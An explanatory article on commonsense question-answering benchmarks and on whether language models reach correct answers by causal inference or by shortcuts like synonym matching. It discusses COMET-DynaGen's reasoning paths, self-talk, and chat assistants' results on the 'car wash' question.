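# Do language models' correct commonsense answers come from explanatory reasoning or from shortcuts such as synonymy?

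## Commonsense questions, explanatory inference and shortcuts

Researchers use commonsense question answering to test whether a computer program can handle everyday situations. The answers depend on knowledge that most people have but the text leaves unstated, such as that a big object does not fit into a small container or that people tend to clean up what they spill. Most programs tested today are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They answer many of these questions correctly.

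A correct answer does not show how the model reached it. The model may have worked out a cause, a motive or a precondition, or it may have picked an option because it means nearly the same as a word it has already seen or is a more common phrase. Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi (2019), in *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering*, describe a system that reached the correct answer "joy" through "happy", a near-synonym. The difference matters when the facts change, because a rule that matches words will still give the same answer.

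### Three test formats

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test made of paired sentences as an alternative to the Turing test. Their best-known item is "the trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the task is to name the thing that is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearest noun", will be right half the time on average.

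The designers also ruled out pairs that a reader can settle from single words. If women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or because "they" were carcinogenic, the last word alone shows whether "they" means the women or the pills. Good pairs were hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that Davis wrote most of the online collection by hand over a month in 2010, at about three schemas an hour. The standard set has only 285 sentences.

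Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2019) built a larger set of questions, *CommonsenseQA*, from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between concepts. They chose groups of concepts that share a link to the same starting concept, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", which the graph places at a river. Crowd workers then wrote three questions per group, each with a different member as its only right answer. One worker asked where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The right answer is "waterfall", and the wrong options are "bridge", "valley", "pebble" (another concept from the graph) and "mountain" (the worker's own addition). Two other workers checked each question, and the researchers kept the 12,247 questions that at least one of them answered correctly.

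*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains 37,588 questions about what someone wants, feels, needs or will do next. In one, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared all over the floor, and the choices for what she will want to do next are to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. For each item, crowd workers turned a bare event ("PersonX spills ___ all over the floor") into a short story with a question and right answers. Workers also wrote some of the wrong answers, which were meant to be subtly wrong. Other wrong answers are right answers to a different question about the same story. For example, "have slippery hands" fits the question of what happened before the spill, so it can serve as a wrong answer to the question of what comes next.

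### How a model picks an option

A language model gives a probability to every string of words that could follow a text. The simplest way to make it answer a multiple-choice question is to feed it the question, look up how probable each option is as a continuation, and take the highest. The model works through an option piece by piece (the pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words), and the probability of the whole is a product:

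P(option | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Long options have more factors and so tend to come out lower. Many researchers therefore average the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying.

That does not remove every distortion, because synonyms of the right answer can compete with it for probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, take a CommonsenseQA question about what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with options including "whirlpool bath", "puddle" and "cup". A model may well put so much probability on "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list, that the rare phrase "whirlpool bath" gets less than "puddle". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this loss as the probability of all synonyms of an option minus the probability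 of the option itself, summed over the options. According to the same paper, the competition cannot change the choice if the probability on strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options.

Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to divide by how probable the option was anyway:

score = P(option | question) ÷ P(option | neutral prompt)

The score divides an option's probability given the question by its probability given a neutral prompt, which for CommonsenseQA was the string "? the answer is:". The second probability is the answer prior, the probability the model assigns to an answer before taking the situation into account. An option scores high when the question makes it much more likely than it would otherwise be. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%, though it lowered accuracy on a few other datasets.

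Many chat assistants do not expose these probabilities. For those, researchers ask for an answer in words or as a letter, repeat the question several times, and count the answers.

### ConceptNet and ATOMIC

CommonsenseQA is built on a graph called ConceptNet. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 8 million words and phrases and over 21 million links between them, most of which come from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Each link is a triple such as (dog, HasA, tail). The 36 core relations include Causes, HasPrerequisite (dreaming requires sleeping) and MotivatedByGoal (people compete in order to win), but also Synonym ("thankful" and "grateful"). So a path through ConceptNet can mix explanatory links with synonym links, and the labels distinguish them.

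*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), the source of SocialIQa's bare events, contains no dictionary links. It asked crowd workers what usually accompanies some 24,000 everyday events and collected 877,108 if-then statements of nine types. The types cover a person's intent, what the person needs to do first, what the person feels, wants and experiences afterwards, how others would describe the person, and what other people involved feel, want and experience. For example, if X makes Y's coffee, then X wanted to be helpful, X first needed to put coffee in the filter, and X gets thanked. Y's listed reactions include both "grateful" and "appreciative". A system that learns from such data can therefore produce a series of near-synonyms and label each as an emotional reaction, so the label on a link is not enough to tell what kind of step it is.

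### What counts as explanatory inference

An explanatory inference, in the sense used from here on, is a step in reasoning that meets three conditions:

- it adds something that the question does not state;
- it links to the answer by cause, motive, purpose or precondition;
- the answer would change if it were false.

In the example of Alex and the spilled food, "Alex wants the floor clean" passes because the story does not mention it, it is a motive for mopping, and "mop up" would no longer be the best answer if Alex were happy to leave the floor as it is. "Alex made a mess" fails because it repeats the story, and "To mop up is to clean" fails because it only explains what a word means. "Alex owns a fridge" is probably true, but it fails because it does not affect which answer is best.

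The last condition of this working definition can reject a good inference, because people often have more than one reason for what they do. Alex might mop because the floor is slippery and also because guests are coming, and she would still mop if only one of these were false. The inference then fails the condition unless the tester removes both reasons together.

The studies use several definitions. Talmor and colleagues went through 100 CommonsenseQA questions and noted which skills a human would use to answer them, often more than one per question. Cause and effect came up in 23%, purpose in 18% and preconditions in 3%. The most common skill, at 41%, was knowing which things are found near each other. Many questions in a standard commonsense test therefore need no explanatory inference in the sense above, and a high score on the whole test is only weak evidence of it. In *The Model Says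 Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define their target by behaviour and make no claim about what happens inside the model. They count a model as selective if it chooses one action when an unstated requirement applies and the other action when the requirement is removed.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that yields right answers on a test without the inference the test's makers intended. The term owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Geirhos and colleagues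 define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They also distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a model actually learns.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) describe shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may not hold at test time. Synonymy fits both accounts a little awkwardly. "Happy" and "joy" mean nearly the same thing in any test, so a rule that connects them can still work on a new dataset where the star-and-moon rule would fail. Using that rule is a shortcut only if the question was meant to test a different inference.

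Five kinds come up again and again in commonsense tests.

A synonym step reaches the answer by renaming something already stated or inferred, as from "happy" to "joy".

Lexical overlap means words shared between the question and an option. Choosing options by overlap gives the right answer to "Where do people park cars?" if "car park" is an option. It fails on another of the river questions in CommonsenseQA, about where to stand to see water falling without getting wet, because overlap points to "waterfall" but the answer is "bridge".

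Word association relies on words that often appear together in ordinary text, so the question and answer need not share any words. Levesque and colleagues warn against a sentence in which a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" are associated regardless of what the bus is doing. For the same reason, Talmor and colleagues told their workers not to write "open" in a question whose answer is "door". The mopping question probably allows this shortcut too, since "spilled", "floor" and "mess" all suggest a mop.

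A model's strong prior towards certain answers can also look like understanding. Bosselut and colleagues note that "happy" is a common answer to questions about how somebody feels, regardless of what has happened to them. Li and colleagues similarly point out that a model that always favours the cautious option in practical advice will correctly answer every question that calls for caution.

A model can also find the right answer from the options alone. If the wrong answers in a test tend to be nastier than the right ones, choosing the nicest answer will beat chance, and some models do beat chance without seeing the question. Sap and colleagues built SocialIQa with this in mind. They found that wrong answers borrowed from a different question were much closer in emotional tone to the right ones than wrong answers that workers had made up. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered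 Agents* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models also rely on negation words and on position.

### One item, answered twice

Here is an invented item in the style of SocialIQa. Priya has been up all night with a sick child. In the morning Tom makes her a coffee, and she gives him a thankful smile. How does Priya feel towards Tom: grateful, resentful or bored?

One way to answer is to reason about the situation. Priya is exhausted after a night like that, and Tom presumably made the coffee because he noticed and wanted to help. People tend to feel grateful to someone who helps them on purpose. The story states neither her exhaustion nor Tom's motive. If he had made the coffee only to hurry her out of the door, "grateful" would be a much worse answer.

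The other way is to find "thankful" in the text and note that "grateful" means the same, without considering the night, the child or the coffee.

The inference and the synonym rule both give the right answer, so the original item cannot show which one a model used. If we delete "thankful", the inference still leads to "grateful", but the synonym rule has nothing to match. If Priya instead fakes a thankful smile, most readers would switch to "resentful", while the synonym rule would still choose "grateful". The original and the fake-smile version form a minimal pair, meaning two items that differ by one small edit that should reverse the answer. The trophy and suitcase example works the same way.

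A synonym step is not always a fault. The original item tells the reader how Priya feels, so recognising a paraphrase is a fair way to answer it. Some items also test word meaning directly. Talmor and colleagues found that 6% of their sample required knowing a definition. More importantly, most inferences have to end with some matching of words. A reader who works out that Alex will want to clean the floor still has to recognise that "mop up" means this. With "thankful" deleted, a model might infer from the story that Priya appreciates the help and then choose "grateful" as a synonym. That synonym step is harmless because the model has already inferred the feeling from the story. A synonym step is a problem when the test's makers wanted an inference and the model only matched synonyms.

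### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Evidence for one of three different claims is often presented as evidence for another. The first claim, which is about the test, is that a shortcut can solve the item. The second, which is about the model, is that the model uses the shortcut when it sees the whole item. The third is that the model's stated reasoning produced its answer, and researchers call the reasoning faithful when this is true.

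Studies of natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, show that a model doesn't always use the shortcuts available to it. Programs that see only the second sentence do better than chance, so the test sets contain shortcuts. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took items that such a program had got right and edited the rest of each item so that the right answer changed. A model trained on whole items still used the context, even when there were strong cues against it in the part the program had seen. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this test on more tasks and datasets, with more mixed results. Models trained on whole items may still rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and the data.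 Finding a shortcut in a test is therefore a reason to check whether the model uses it.

The opposite mistake is to infer how a system reached its answers from the fact that they are correct. By 2019 several systems had scored above 90% on Winograd schemas. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers, concluded that they had been wrong to assume that a machine needs commonsense reasoning to resolve the pronouns just because people seem to use it. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that, by default, researchers not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim the ability, but it does not show that the model used a shortcut.

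Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal how it reached its answer. In 2013 several researchers suggested requiring entrants to the Winograd challenge to explain each answer, but the organisers left this requirement out because they saw no clear way to grade explanations. Current models readily explain themselves, often in a chain of thought written before the answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats the faithfulness of that text as unsettled. A model could write at length about Priya's sleepless night even if it picked "grateful" because of "thankful". It could also explain only that Priya is grateful because she is thankful, yet correctly switch its answer when the smile turns out to be fake.

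## Case reports: right answers whose reasoning path can be read

The system that reached "joy" through "happy" generates short statements about a situation before it picks an answer, and a reader can look up which statements raised the score of which answer. Bosselut and colleagues called it COMET-CGA in the first version of their paper, from 2019, and COMET-DynaGen in the version published in 2021. The figures below come from the 2021 version unless marked otherwise.

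### How COMET-DynaGen scores an answer

In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on the if-then statements of ATOMIC to write new ones. Given an event and one of ATOMIC's nine types of link, such as what the person will want afterwards, COMET completes the statement. People rated up to 77.5% of its top suggestions as good, so more than a fifth were not.

COMET-DynaGen applies COMET to SocialIQa without training on any of SocialIQa's own questions, a set-up that researchers call zero-shot. First, COMET generates inferences from the situation. Each one gets a score, which is the average log-probability of its n tokens:

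score(inference) = (1/n) × Σ log P(token i | situation, link type, earlier tokens)

A few rules then remove junk, such as the output "none" and duplicates that differ only in punctuation.

Next, the system turns each inference into a short sentence ("happy" becomes "PersonX is happy") and gives it to COMET in place of the situation. COMET scores every answer option against every inference, so ten inferences and three options make thirty paths. The system adds the two scores along each path and sums the paths that end in the same answer. It also counts a direct path from the situation to each answer, with no inference in between. The system chooses the option with the highest total.

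A path in this system is therefore part of the calculation that produced the answer, while an explanation that a model writes in words may not be. But a neural network produces each score, so the reader can see that "drained" scored well after "wants to go home" and has to guess why.

In Bosselut and colleagues' illustration of the nine link types, some entries with causal labels restate the event. For the event in which a person puts their trust in someone else, the listed intention is "to be trusting" and the listed reaction includes "trusting".

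### The correction for common answers

To remove the advantage of common answers, Bosselut and colleagues subtract the answer prior:

score(answer, given an inference) = log P(answer | inference, question) − log P(answer | question)

This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. For the second term they needed COMET's score for an answer without any situation, so they replaced the situation with the single word "PersonX", which begins every event in COMET's ATOMIC training data. The correction that Holtzman and colleagues later tested on GPT-3 has the same form. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still applies this correction to CommonsenseQA, but adjusts only for length on SocialIqa.

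The numbers in this table are invented. The first two rows belong to a story about a long errand, and the last two to one in which Sam's lost dog walks back in after three days.

| Inference | Answer | P(answer, given inference and question) | P(answer, given question) | Difference of logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wants to go home | happy | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| wants to go home | drained | 0.02 | 0.002 | 2.30 |
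| is happy | joyful | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.08 |
| is happy | relieved | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.10 |

In the errand story, "happy" is five times as probable as "drained" after the inference, so a system that used probability alone would choose "happy". But the inference halves the probability of "happy" and makes "drained" ten times as likely, so the corrected score favours "drained", as intended.

In the dog story, the correction does not prevent a synonym step, because the inference "is happy" still favours "joyful", which means nearly the same. Most readers would say that Sam is relieved, because they assume that Sam was worried. If COMET also generated "was worried", that path might favour "relieved" and give it the higher total, but the correction would not contribute to that result.

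The reason lies in a symmetry that Holtzman and colleagues also point out. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | inference, question) ÷ P(answer | question) = P(inference | answer, question) ÷ P(inference | question)

The last term is the same for every answer, so for any one inference, the winning answer is the one that makes the inference most probable. For example, somebody who is joyful is almost certainly happy, while somebody who is relieved may be mainly exhausted.

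Turney, in *Mining the Web for Synonyms*, used the same ratio on purpose to find synonyms. His program counted the web pages on which two words appeared close together and divided that count by the number of pages containing the candidate word. On a question about which of four words is closest in meaning to "levied", "imposed" scored about 0.0020 and the runner-up, "believed", about 0.00004. The program correctly answered 59 of 80 synonym questions from an English test (74%), compared with an average of 64.5% for college applicants from non-English-speaking countries. Turney had to add a rule about the word "not", because opposites such as "big" and "small" otherwise tended to score as high as synonyms. His counts came from web pages and COMET's probabilities come from a trained model, so the comparison is only an analogy. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language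 Understanding* (2026) notes that words with high mutual information are usually related in meaning, as "drink" and "coffee" are, but leaves open how well mutual information tracks plausibility.

The correction also applies only to answers. Each inference keeps its uncorrected average log-probability, so if COMET tends to generate "is happy" for many kinds of scenes, that tendency still affects the total score.

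### Four examples from SocialIQa

Bosselut and colleagues show four items with the paths that contributed most.

In the first case, Jesse drives Ash to the airport and drops them off with ease, and the question is how Jesse feels afterwards. The system correctly answers "drained" through the intermediate step "Jesse wants to go home". The researchers present this as the strength of their method, because the story never states that wish.

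I would be less convinced than they are, a reader might reply, and with some reason.

Wanting to go home does not make anybody drained. If anything, being tired makes people want to go home, so the wish is at best a clue to the feeling. The question is about a feeling, and the other two options are "went to the ticket counter" and "dropped me off at the airport", so a system that simply picks the feeling will get this item right. "Drained" would still be the best option if Jesse wanted to go to the beach, so the reasoning path fails the last condition of the working definition. The two airport options are probably among those that Sap and colleagues borrowed from other questions.

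The second path is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. Quinn has jumped off the roof of his house and has trouble breathing, and the question is how to describe him. The system chose "foolish" over "patient" and "light-headed" through the inference "Quinn gets hurt". The same system without generated inferences got this item wrong, which suggests that the inferences made the difference. Getting hurt is a consequence of the jump and a reason to call it foolish. But people can get hurt through no fault of their own, so the explanation also needs the fact that Quinn jumped on purpose and could have seen the danger. An injury also seems to support "light-headed" at least as directly.

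In another example, Alex notices children singing at a playground, and the question is what will happen to Alex. The options are to hurt the children, "joy", and to tell the children to stop. The system chose "joy" because it had inferred that Alex is happy. Bosselut and colleagues comment that this choice, while correct, is "merely leveraging synonymy".

That is a fair description of the last step, but the word "happy" does not appear in the story. COMET had to generate it, and whether the whole path counts as reasoning depends on how. If the pleasant scene led COMET to "happy", then the inference came first and the synonym step only matched it to the wording of an option. If COMET generates "happy" for most scenes, the path contains no inference about Alex. The printed path looks the same in both cases, but one could test this by changing the story so that the children sing at a funeral.

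In a second test, a system labels the emotions of characters in short stories. Before scoring the label "joy", the researchers themselves replaced it with the synonym "happy", presumably because COMET's inferences take that form.

In the last example, Taylor is close to winning a game and runs straight for home plate. The question is what Taylor will want to do next, and the official answer is "wanted to score". One path reaches that answer through "Taylor wants to be home". Bosselut and colleagues observe that this path selects the correct answer but that humans would not consider it explanatory. The system as a whole got the item wrong, because a stronger path through "Taylor wants to celebrate" led it to an option about celebrating.

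They do not explain why it fails, so any account is interpretation. Most likely, COMET took "home" from "home plate" and lost the baseball sense. Wanting to be in one's house is no reason to want to score. If "home" is read in the baseball sense, being home practically is scoring, and the path becomes another synonym step. Wanting to go home may also be a stock inference for anyone who is out somewhere, since a version of it appears in Jesse's case too. Bosselut and colleagues found such failures more common when the situation runs over several sentences. Later work on a related weakness, *COMET-M* (2023), describes a successor trained on human-written inferences for sentences that contain several events.

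Two of the four official answers are open to dispute. Jesse did the drive "with ease", which hardly suggests "drained", and "wanted to score" is an odd answer to a question about what comes next. SocialIQa has many such items. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) had five people rate each answer option for 125 SocialIQa questions without seeing the other options. In 22.4% of the questions, the option rated most plausible was not the official answer. For example, when Ash retakes a failed test and redeems themselves, people rated "proud" above "relieved" and "accomplished", but the official answer is one of the latter two. When the official answer is doubtful, the reasoning that leads to it is hard to judge because there may be no good explanation for that answer.

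### How much the generated inferences added

COMET-DynaGen answered 52.6% of SocialIQa's test questions correctly, where guessing gives 33%. It answered 49.0% correctly when it used only the direct path, without the generated inferences. The net difference is about 80 questions out of 2,224, so the inferences may have corrected more than 80 answers while making other correct answers wrong. GPT-2 with 762 million parameters, an ordinary language model of the time, reached 42.4%, and people reached 84.4%.

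These results are now dated. By 2024, GPT-4 agreed with the official answer on 81.7% of the SocialIQa questions that Palta and colleagues gave it, against 89.1% for people. But it still matters that the inferences contributed so little. The system would probably have answered most of the questions it got right correctly without them, and a readable path to an answer may not have determined that answer.

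Other results support the same conclusion. Graphs averaging 10.6 nodes did as well on the development set as graphs averaging 83.0, so more inferences did not help. In the 2019 version, the gain from the graph also depended on which language model COMET was built on. With the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, the graph raised accuracy on the development set from 48.7% to 49.6%, but with the original GPT, accuracy was 49.1% with or without the graph.

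Because SocialIQa was derived from ATOMIC, the researchers checked whether COMET could have memorised the answers. They found matches between ATOMIC's training statements and 34 of the 1,954 development questions (1.7%). Their system still beat the baselines without those questions. The search matched word stems, so it would have missed paraphrases.

### Self-talk

Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, also asked people to judge the intermediate statements. In self-talk, a language model completes a stock opening such as "What is the purpose of" into a question about the situation, then answers it. The answer serves as a "clarification". If the item asks which of two graduates found a job less quickly, a clarification might be that the purpose of an internship is to help people find jobs. The same model, or a second one, scores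 each option together with each clarification and picks the option with the best single score. One clarification therefore determines the answer, whereas COMET-DynaGen sums its paths.

On SocialIQa, self-talk raised test accuracy from 41.1% to 43.9%. On CommonsenseQA it lowered accuracy from 34.0% to 26.9%.

Shwartz and colleagues then collected clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, up to 50 for each combination of dataset and source. The sources included language models, ConceptNet and COMET. Three crowd workers judged each clarification by majority vote. They found most of the understandable ones relevant and factually correct, but only about 40% helpful for solving the item.

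So in this sample, models often reached the right answer with the help of a statement that people found unhelpful. Shwartz and colleagues suggest that such statements may still raise the score by adding relevant words. In one of their examples, Jan has come home from a week's holiday in Hawaii, and the question is what she will want to do next. The right answer is "return to work", and the clarification is "Vacation is the opposite of work." This gives no reason for going back, but it gives the model the word "work". Clarifications from ConceptNet are especially likely to do this, because the researchers built them from links between words in the question and words in the answer options.

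There are other explanations for the low figure. Any added text shifts the scores a little, so some wrong answers will turn right by luck. On CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell, more answers must have turned from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Raters can also be too strict. When the researchers checked a sample of clarifications rated relevant but unhelpful, they found that 10% did help to some extent and that the raters had thought them too trivial. The content was also related to the outcome, since about 60% of the clarifications behind right answers were factually correct, against 12% of those behind wrong ones.

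*ArT* (2021) distinguishes knowledge that corrects a wrong prediction from knowledge that leaves a right prediction unchanged. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, its method produced twice as much of the first kind as self-talk did. The distinction would also be useful for COMET-DynaGen, where a path to a right answer could involve either kind.

People liked a stronger model's statements much better. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 five human-written examples and had it write the statements. Two experts rated the statements that had turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, without knowing which had happened. They judged 93% of the statements that corrected an answer to be helpful, and 21% of those that made a right answer wrong. The datasets were about numbers and school science, and the raters were specialists,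 so the gap between 40% and 93% does not measure GPT-3's improvement alone.

Even a helpful statement can change a model's answer through word overlap. Liu and colleagues give the CommonsenseQA question of what a woman gained by always helping at the senior center. The model at first assigned a probability of 0.97 to "feel better" and 0.02 to the official answer, "happiness". With the statement "People who help others are usually happier" added, it assigned 0.98 to "happiness". The statement is a sensible generalisation about causes, and most raters would call it helpful, but it supports "feel better" almost as well. Only "happiness" shares a root with "happier", and that overlap probably accounts for much of the change.

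### Who decides that a path explains

The four SocialIQa examples show that a system can reach a right answer through a synonym, and that a path can favour the right answer for reasons people would reject. The examples don't show how often either happens, because Bosselut and colleagues chose them and do not count the cases of each kind. They also rely on their own judgement of what is explanatory. Their praise for the "drained" path shows how far that judgement can differ from a stricter test.

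More raters would help with only part of this, because reading an argument changes how plausible its conclusion seems. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings of answers to commonsense questions. On average, people rated an answer higher after reading a model-written argument for it and lower after reading one against it. A rater who sees "wants to go home" next to "drained" may well work out the connection themselves and credit the system with it.

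For a fairer count, researchers would draw paths at random, include those that led to wrong answers, and not tell the raters which those were, as Liu and colleagues did. They could also score how much a path adds beyond the question and the answer. To learn whether the path mattered to the system, though, they have to change it, for instance by corrupting the knowledge graph, and see whether the answer changes.

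## Observations of chat assistants: the car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kevin asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's assistant all said to walk, which would leave the car at home. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) traces the question to Kevin's post and counts 943 comments in the discussion that followed on the forum Hacker News. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics on social media took such answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

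The shortcut in the car wash question leads to the wrong answer, unlike the one that took Bosselut and colleagues' system from "happy" to "joy". The short distance is a salient cue, and a model that goes by distance alone will recommend walking. That is good advice for most nearby errands, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The model must infer this precondition because the question doesn't state it, and walking would be fine if somebody else were bringing the car. Li and colleagues confirmed the influence of distance by varying it. Six of seven models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

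### The 53-model test

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question through Opper, a company that sells access to models from many developers. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a reasoning field. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Which |
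| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | including Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) and Sonar Pro (4) |
| 0 | 33 | including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all Llama and Mistral models |

The wrong answers were much alike: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment.

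Of the 53 models, 38 gave the same answer all ten times, so most were not guessing. Ten coin flips would all match only about once in 500 attempts. But consistently right answers don't show how a model reached them. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time, while the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. One question isn't enough to tell whether Flash Lite applied the precondition or simply leans towards "drive" in questions of this kind.

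The data company Rapidata gave the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the models did better. Some of the people who said "walk" may have read the question differently, since it leaves out the car's location. But that ambiguity probably explains little of the models' failure. When Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user profile that placed the user at home and the car in the driveway, the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials.

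### Right answers for other reasons

Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro were among the 11 models that answered correctly in the single run. Both argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. This argument is causal and adds information that is not in the question, but it does not explain why driving is the right answer. The car would have to be at the car wash even if walking caused no pollution.

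In the ten-run test, Sonar repeated the argument it had given with its first, correct answer, but concluded every time that the user should walk. The argument is therefore very unlikely to have determined either answer. A tester who recorded only the first answer would have counted Sonar as a success.

A model can also mention the reason for the right answer and still answer wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the wash anyway, and then chose "walk". Jo found the same pattern in about a tenth of that model's wrong answers. Since a model can also give the right answer without the reason, a test that scores only the answer or only the reason will miss the other.

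### Scoring the answer and the reason separately

Jo's first study tested which part of a prompt changes the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of six conditions, with the car wash at 100 metres. Without any instructions, it never recommended driving. Jo then told it to act as an expert adviser and to work through STAR, a job interview framework (situation, task, action, result). The role alone had no effect, but with the role and STAR together, the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials.

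STAR makes the model write down the goal before it recommends anything, but adds no facts about cars. The "task" line was about the car in all 17 right answers, for example getting it to the car wash, and about the person in the three wrong ones. This suggests the written goal influenced the answer, although Jo did not edit the task lines to see whether the answer would change.

The knowledge that a car wash needs a car was available to the model. After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. In the three conditions without STAR, the model then corrected its answer at least 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that the follow-up question is a strong hint, but the model could not have used it without that knowledge.

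In a second study in March 2026, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) moved the STAR instructions into the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. This time Jo also counted the responses that named the precondition. With the original ten-line STAR prompt, all 20 responses recommended driving and named the precondition, and a repeat with 100 trials gave the same result. With the product's prompt and one user profile, no response did either of these things. With a different profile, 6 of 20 responses recommended driving and 7 named the precondition, but only 2 did both. That leaves 4 that only recommended driving, 5 that only named the precondition, and 9 that did neither.

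| | Named the precondition | Did not name it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scored as recommending driving | 2 | 4 |
| Not scored as recommending driving | 5 | 9 |

The model was right in 2 of the 7 responses that named the precondition (29%) and in 4 of the 13 that did not (31%). In this condition, naming the precondition had almost no connection with being right.

The product's prompt asked for 30 to 60 words in most answers and told the model to lead with specifics, so in the four right answers that gave no reason, the model may have applied the precondition without stating it. The sample is also small. Six right answers in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%.

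The scoring method adds more doubt. Jo's first scorer looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every response that discussed both as ambiguous, which made it useless. The replacement searches for 14 phrasings that recommend driving and 9 that recommend walking. If a response contains both kinds, one kind has to outnumber the other by two to one. Another 12 patterns look for the precondition, and a response that expresses it differently counts as not naming it.

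One response from an informal test shows how hard scoring can be. It opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR, noted that the car has to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo treats the opening as the committed answer, but a phrase count could score the response as either walking or driving. Jo reasonably argues that conditions at 0% and 100% leave little room for scoring errors. But the split between right answers and reasons comes from the mixed condition, where misreading two or three responses would change the result. Jo has published the responses, and 20 are few enough to read by hand.

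Jo began this work because the coaching product had once answered "drive" when other assistants said "walk". The second paper concludes that this was probably a side effect of the persona in the user's profile and had little to do with STAR. Both studies use one question and one family of models, so they show that an answer and the reason given for it can differ in correctness, but not how often this happens in general.

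### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) extended the idea to 100 questions in March 2026. Tang built each of its 20 five-question categories around a tempting rule that gives the wrong answer. In one category, which has the same structure as the car wash question, the owner of a boat that needs repair asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore. In another, someone whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the solution or call the provider. A judge model compared each response's conclusion with the official answer.

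| Model | Right answers | Questions right on every run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

Models averaged 40.0% on the category with the boat, one of the two hardest. Claude Opus 4.6 got 73% of its questions right and GPT-4o got none right. Tang had no human comparison group, so the claim that people find these questions trivially easy is an assumption, and the car wash result gives some reason to doubt it.

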